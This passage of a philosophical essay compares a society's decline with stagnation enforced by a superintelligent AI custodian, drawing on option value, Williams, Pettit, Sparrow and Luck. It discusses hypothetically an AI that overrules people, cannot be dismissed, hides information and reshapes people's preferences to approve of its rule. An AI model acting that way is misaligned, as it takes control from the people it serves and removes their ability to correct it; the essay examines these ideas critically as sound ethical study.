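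Suppose a stagnant society has two centuries ahead of it, and each century of stagnation is worth 10. After the first century, people could permanently restart progress. The second century would then be worth 16 if the restart went well and 2 if it went badly, with equal chances, for an average of 9. If people had to decide today, they would choose two centuries of stagnation, worth 20, over a planned restart, worth 19. The option to restart would seem to be worth nothing, since they wouldn't use it.

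But suppose they discover during the first century how a restart would go. They can then restart if it would go well and otherwise stay as they are, which gives an expected value of

10 + ½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 23

A closed custody or a dead end is worth only 20, so the exit is worth 3, even though life in the first century is equally good with or without it. People should be willing to give up as much as 3 of the first century's 10 to keep the exit open.

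All of the exit's value comes from what people learn in the first century. If their evidence is right 75 per cent of the time, a favourable finding raises the expected value of a restart to 12.5, and the exit is worth 1.25. If their evidence is right less than about 57 per cent of the time, a restart is worth less than 10 even after a favourable finding, so the exit is worth nothing. A right to vote for release is therefore worth little if the custodian controls what people learn.

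Studies of real decisions disagree about how much such flexibility is worth. One study the OECD describes found that flexibility mattered much less to the conservation of Costa Rican forests than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in an Iowa lake, however, the implied cost of committing at once, instead of learning for another year, was over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

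The original result covers all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to accept a closed custody. Economists have disputed how far it extends to choices of degree, such as how strictly to limit research. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue that it applies widely and that the genuine exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

Restarting progress may be irreversible too, since people can't easily forget how to make a new pathogen. If so, the argument is also a reason not to rush out of stagnation. It is a reason to prefer a halt that can be lifted to one that can't, and sometimes to prefer such a halt to immediate progress.

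Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only one way. This includes a century lost to a decline that society could still reverse. The loss of later choices matters here, and stagnation with no way out removes those choices as completely whether or not an AI enforces it. The economic argument therefore supports keeping the ability to change course but gives no separate reason to object to enforcement.

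### Correcting wrongs that nobody has noticed

In the two-century example, people know which question they need to answer. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that societies also need to correct mistakes they haven't identified. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility, and gives two reasons to think that our society is probably committing one unknowingly.

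The first is that nearly every past society did terrible things while thinking well of itself. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume that ours is the first generation to get everything right.

His other reason is that we could be wrong in so many ways. We might be mistaken about which beings matter morally, whether we should imprison so many people, or how much we owe the distant poor. If we are 95 per cent confident that each of 15 independent practices is not catastrophic, the probability that none is catastrophic is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. Williams considers this example conservative, because the real list is longer and some items deserve less confidence.

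Opposite policies can both be wrong, so caution alone doesn't solve the problem. A country might fight unjust wars, or it might fail to rescue people from tyrants. Williams argues that a society that tried to affect the world as little as possible might avoid some wrongs, but it would go on neglecting its duties to help others, and its children would be "as ignorant as we are". He recommends rapid intellectual progress, so that people can discover their mistakes, and a flexible society that can act on what they discover. His example of inflexibility is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 but too few states ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and ruled out later amendments on the matter. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have recognised that they might be wrong.

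This argument matters even if people's lives are equally good in all four cases, because the victims may not be people. Williams notes that the United States slaughters about 100 million pigs a year, which would be a catastrophe if pigs had even a small fraction of human moral importance. An open society and a closed one could have equally happy citizens and identical farms, but only the open one could later decide to shut the farms down.

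Suppose a society starts with the 15 doubtful practices, each with a 5 per cent chance of being catastrophic. If it can never change them, it has a 54 per cent chance of still committing at least one serious wrong after a thousand years. If it has a 20 per cent chance per century of recognising and ending each wrong, that probability falls to about 8 per cent. This assumes that the society doesn't adopt new wrongs, as free societies sometimes do.

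The argument counts less clearly against custody than it first appears, because an open decline would leave few people to do the research needed to discover wrongs. Williams says that this takes science and engineering as well as philosophy. To protect dolphins, for instance, people might need to learn that dolphins are self-aware, which nets kill them and how to feed people without those nets.

A halt in technology also needn't prevent moral reform. People in a dead end could still free prisoners or close farms, and a custodian that banned only new technology could let its subjects do the same. A fair comparison has to assume that the custodian allows such reforms. A superintelligent custodian might notice and correct a moral mistake before people recognized it, though nobody could then correct the custodian's mistakes.

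Williams says his argument is partly consequentialist. The ability to correct wrongs matters because it should lead people to correct them, and a society that could reform but never did would still be guilty. He also accepts that extreme sacrifices of freedom or happiness for progress might be wrongs that later generations have to reverse.

### What is wrong with a kind master?

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination gives a reason to think a closed custody is worse than a dead end. He draws on the Roman idea that a slave with an indulgent master is still a slave, because he can do as he likes only while his master permits it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference as removing one of a person's options, replacing it (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. One agent dominates another's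 choice if it has the power to interfere with that choice more or less at will, and non-domination is freedom from this kind of power. An employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her choice to speak, even if he lets her say whatever she wants.

Pettit is mainly concerned with power over basic liberties and doesn't object to every trivial power. Basic liberties are the choices that matter for a good life in a particular society, such as where to live, whom to associate with and how to manage one's own affairs. Under what he calls the eyeball test, people are secure enough in these choices if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

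A ban on building new machines might affect few people directly, but an AI able to enforce it against everyone could also decide where people lived and whom they met. By Pettit's standard, the AI would dominate them even in a generation when it never had to act because nobody tried to break the ban.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Even if an AI had no wish to harm people, they would depend on that not changing. He argues that people subject to a ruler are free only if they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it.

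In a dead end, there is no ruler whose permission people need. A shortage of ore, for example, may still limit their freedom, since Pettit assumes in other work that external or environmental hindrances reduce the freedom of a choice. But under enforced stagnation, the custodian could also decide to take away something else later.

Pettit's theory doesn't fit the simple view that only enforcement matters. Under revocable custody, people can dismiss the AI, so its power is checked and it may not dominate them at all. On this theory, only closed custody is clearly objectionable, and enforcement is much worse when people can't end it. The values R and E therefore can't be added together.

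People also have to control the exit. If the AI's custody would end only if the AI broke down by chance, people might escape one day, but they would have no power over the AI while it worked. Non-domination is therefore narrower than revisability in one way, because it requires control over the ruler, not just some chance of a different future.

Pettit contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more basic evil is subordination, or having an inferior position in a social hierarchy. For Kolodny, subordination requires a real relationship between individual natural persons, at least one of whom registers the difference in power. An AI is not a natural person, so on a strict reading an AI custodian might not subordinate anyone. But Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in another way. Pettit's account also covers a custodian whose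 subjects never suspect it exists. If they found out later, he would say, they would realise they hadn't been fully free.

### Might some domination be acceptable?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to God. An all-knowing, all-powerful God could interfere in every human choice, and nobody could overthrow him. If we should never want anything to dominate us, we should hope that no such God exists, even if he would be perfectly good. People who want God to exist have to reject some step in the argument.

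Luck rejects the idea that we should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines that humanity becomes decadent and decides to destroy alien civilisations to protect its luxuries. An AI that could never act against human interests wouldn't stop the attack, but one that could overrule people would. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have while still letting a good ruler interfere when that is right. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some dominating power over their children because removing it would damage the care and intimacy children need.

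This is a good reply to anyone who thinks domination outweighs everything else. But Luck still describes reduced freedom as a loss that something else has to justify. His ideal ruler would interfere as little as possible, so it would ban all development only if nearly all development threatened something terrible. Children also normally outgrow their parents' power, which people in a closed custody never do. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

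### Does an unused exit benefit anyone?

Welfarists think that outcomes are good or bad only because of how well individual lives go. Suppose people could reverse a decline caused by falling fertility but never do, and take no comfort in being able to. Each of them could then be exactly as well off as a counterpart under an AI-enforced halt that no one can end. If so, a welfarist will ask for whom the reversible decline is better.

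An option can be worth having even if nobody ends up using it, like fire insurance on a house that never burns down. Welfarists can agree, because the insurance might have been needed. In the two-century example, the exit is worth 3 because it gives people a 50 per cent chance of a century that is 6 better. Anyone who has already counted the good lives that an exit might lead to, as the exit-and-ruin calculation did, would count them twice by adding a bonus for openness. The OECD similarly stresses that quasi-option value, the economists' term for the value of the information gained by delaying a decision, is not an additional component of what a forest is worth. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) describes it as the value of learning if people preserve the forest.

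With this reply, welfarism can largely account for the economic argument. It can also account for most of Williams's argument, but not for wrongs that make nobody's life worse, which may include some broken promises.

It doesn't answer Pettit, who thinks domination is objectionable even if the master never uses his power. But a welfarist can offer an explanation for why his examples are persuasive. Real masters are seldom reliably kind, and people under their power worry, flatter them and abandon plans that might displease them. Sparrow expects people to behave the same way towards a superintelligent AI. We may therefore find it hard to imagine a master whose power has no effect on anyone's life, and our objection may really be to the effects we are supposed to ignore.

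Still, explaining where an intuition might come from doesn't prove it wrong. Someone who has carefully imagined a contented slave and still thinks slavery wrongs him has a reason to reject welfarism. The disagreement is about whether something can wrong people without making their lives any worse.

### Who could complain about a permanent halt?

Most of the welfare lost in a permanent halt would have belonged to people who don't exist yet. People who hold a person-affecting view reject Bostrom's assumption that such lives count as much as existing ones. They think one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone who exists, or who will exist in either case. On this view, if a halt prevents a trillion people from being born, those people lose nothing and nobody has wronged them.

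Even most people living under a custodian couldn't complain that it had made them worse off. Its arrival would affect who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive would owe their existence to it. A woman born in its third century couldn't say she would have had a better life if it had never taken over, because she would never have been born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

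She can still complain about what the custodian is doing now, because if it lifted the ban tomorrow, she would be the same person, perhaps with a better life ahead. But the benefit within her lifetime might be small. Suppose she has 40 years left, and without the ban there would be a 0.2 per cent chance each year of a recovery that made life 1.5 times as good from then on. To her, that chance is worth about 0.8 of an extra year of stagnant life. If ending custody also brought a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin each year, her expected loss would be about 0.8 of a year too, so she would gain nothing overall.

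Her complaint about domination is that she lives under a power she can't check. It doesn't depend on the result of these sums, or on who would have lived if history had gone differently. The complaint has no weight on a person-affecting view that counts only welfare, but it could have weight on one that also counts how others treat her. Someone who holds the second kind of view could think a closed custody much worse than a dead end, and still see little difference between a dead end and an open decline. For that person, enforcement would matter more than the loss of a long future.

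### Can welfare really be equal?

The four cases assume that people can live equally well in all of them. Whether this is possible depends on what makes a life go well.

Hedonists think welfare consists only of pleasure and freedom from suffering. On this theory, a custodian could in principle make people's lives exactly as good as those in an open decline, so the test works as intended.

According to desire theories, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Custody is bad for a would-be engineer if it stops her from building engines, and perhaps for anyone who wants humanity to keep advancing after their own death. But an open decline also frustrates people's desires, since the engineer might be free to build her engine but find that nobody is left to make the parts. Custody needn't leave more desires unsatisfied overall, especially if few people want what it forbids.

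Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Typical lists include knowledge, achievement and autonomy, meaning control over one's own life:

- Knowledge grows slowly in an open decline too, but people can learn whatever others have already discovered. Custody would be worse for them if the custodian hid things or lied.
- People can raise children or write symphonies in all four cases. Technological breakthroughs would be rare in an open decline, impossible in a dead end and forbidden under custody.
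- Autonomy differs most. A shortage of researchers can defeat someone's plan, but a custodian can overrule her decision to try it.

If autonomy is part of welfare, stagnation enforced by an AI provides less welfare than stagnation caused by falling fertility when health and enjoyment are the same. For example, if autonomy makes up a fifth of welfare and the AI halves it, welfare is 10 per cent lower, other things being equal. To make up the difference, the AI would have to increase the welfare people get from everything else by 12.5 per cent.

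After that compensation, total welfare is equal again. Anyone who still thinks custody is worse can't appeal to autonomy's contribution to welfare, because the comparison already includes it. They need a different kind of reason, such as Pettit's claim that people shouldn't have a master at all.

### People shaped to approve

A custodian could avoid frustrating anyone's desires by changing what people want. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that people may one day be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot, for example, could make his faith immune to any evidence. People might likewise make themselves permanently content with custody, or the custodian might do this to their children.

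Upbringing shapes everyone's preferences, so a preference doesn't count for less simply because it came from outside. A woman who grew up in a farming village may love farming because her parents did, but she may also visit a city, hear what other people think of village life and decide to go home. Her preference deserves respect partly because she could have changed her mind. If a custodian has fixed someone's approval of the ban, that person can hear every objection to it and still be unable to change their mind.

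For a hedonist, shaping people in this way does no harm if they enjoy their lives. A simple desire theory may even recommend it, since making people want what they already have is an easy way to satisfy their desires. Some desire theorists avoid this result by counting only the desires people would have if they were well informed and free to reflect. On an objective-list theory, these people still lack autonomy, and perhaps knowledge, however satisfied they feel.

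Their approval also wouldn't free them from domination, which for Pettit depends on the custodian's power, not on how anyone feels about it. Kolodny counts gratitude for a stronger person's restraint as a way of submitting to that person. So between humans, a grateful subject could be subordinate partly because she is grateful.

Such approval is also not evidence that custody is good. Suppose a particular custody has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and that independent people would approve of it with a probability of 80 per cent if it were good and 30 per cent if it were bad. Their approval would raise the chance that it is good to about 73 per cent. If the custodian has ensured that people approve in either case, their approval leaves the chance at 50 per cent. Custody itself could be one of the unnoticed wrongs that Williams describes, and people shaped to approve of it would be unlikely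 to find out.
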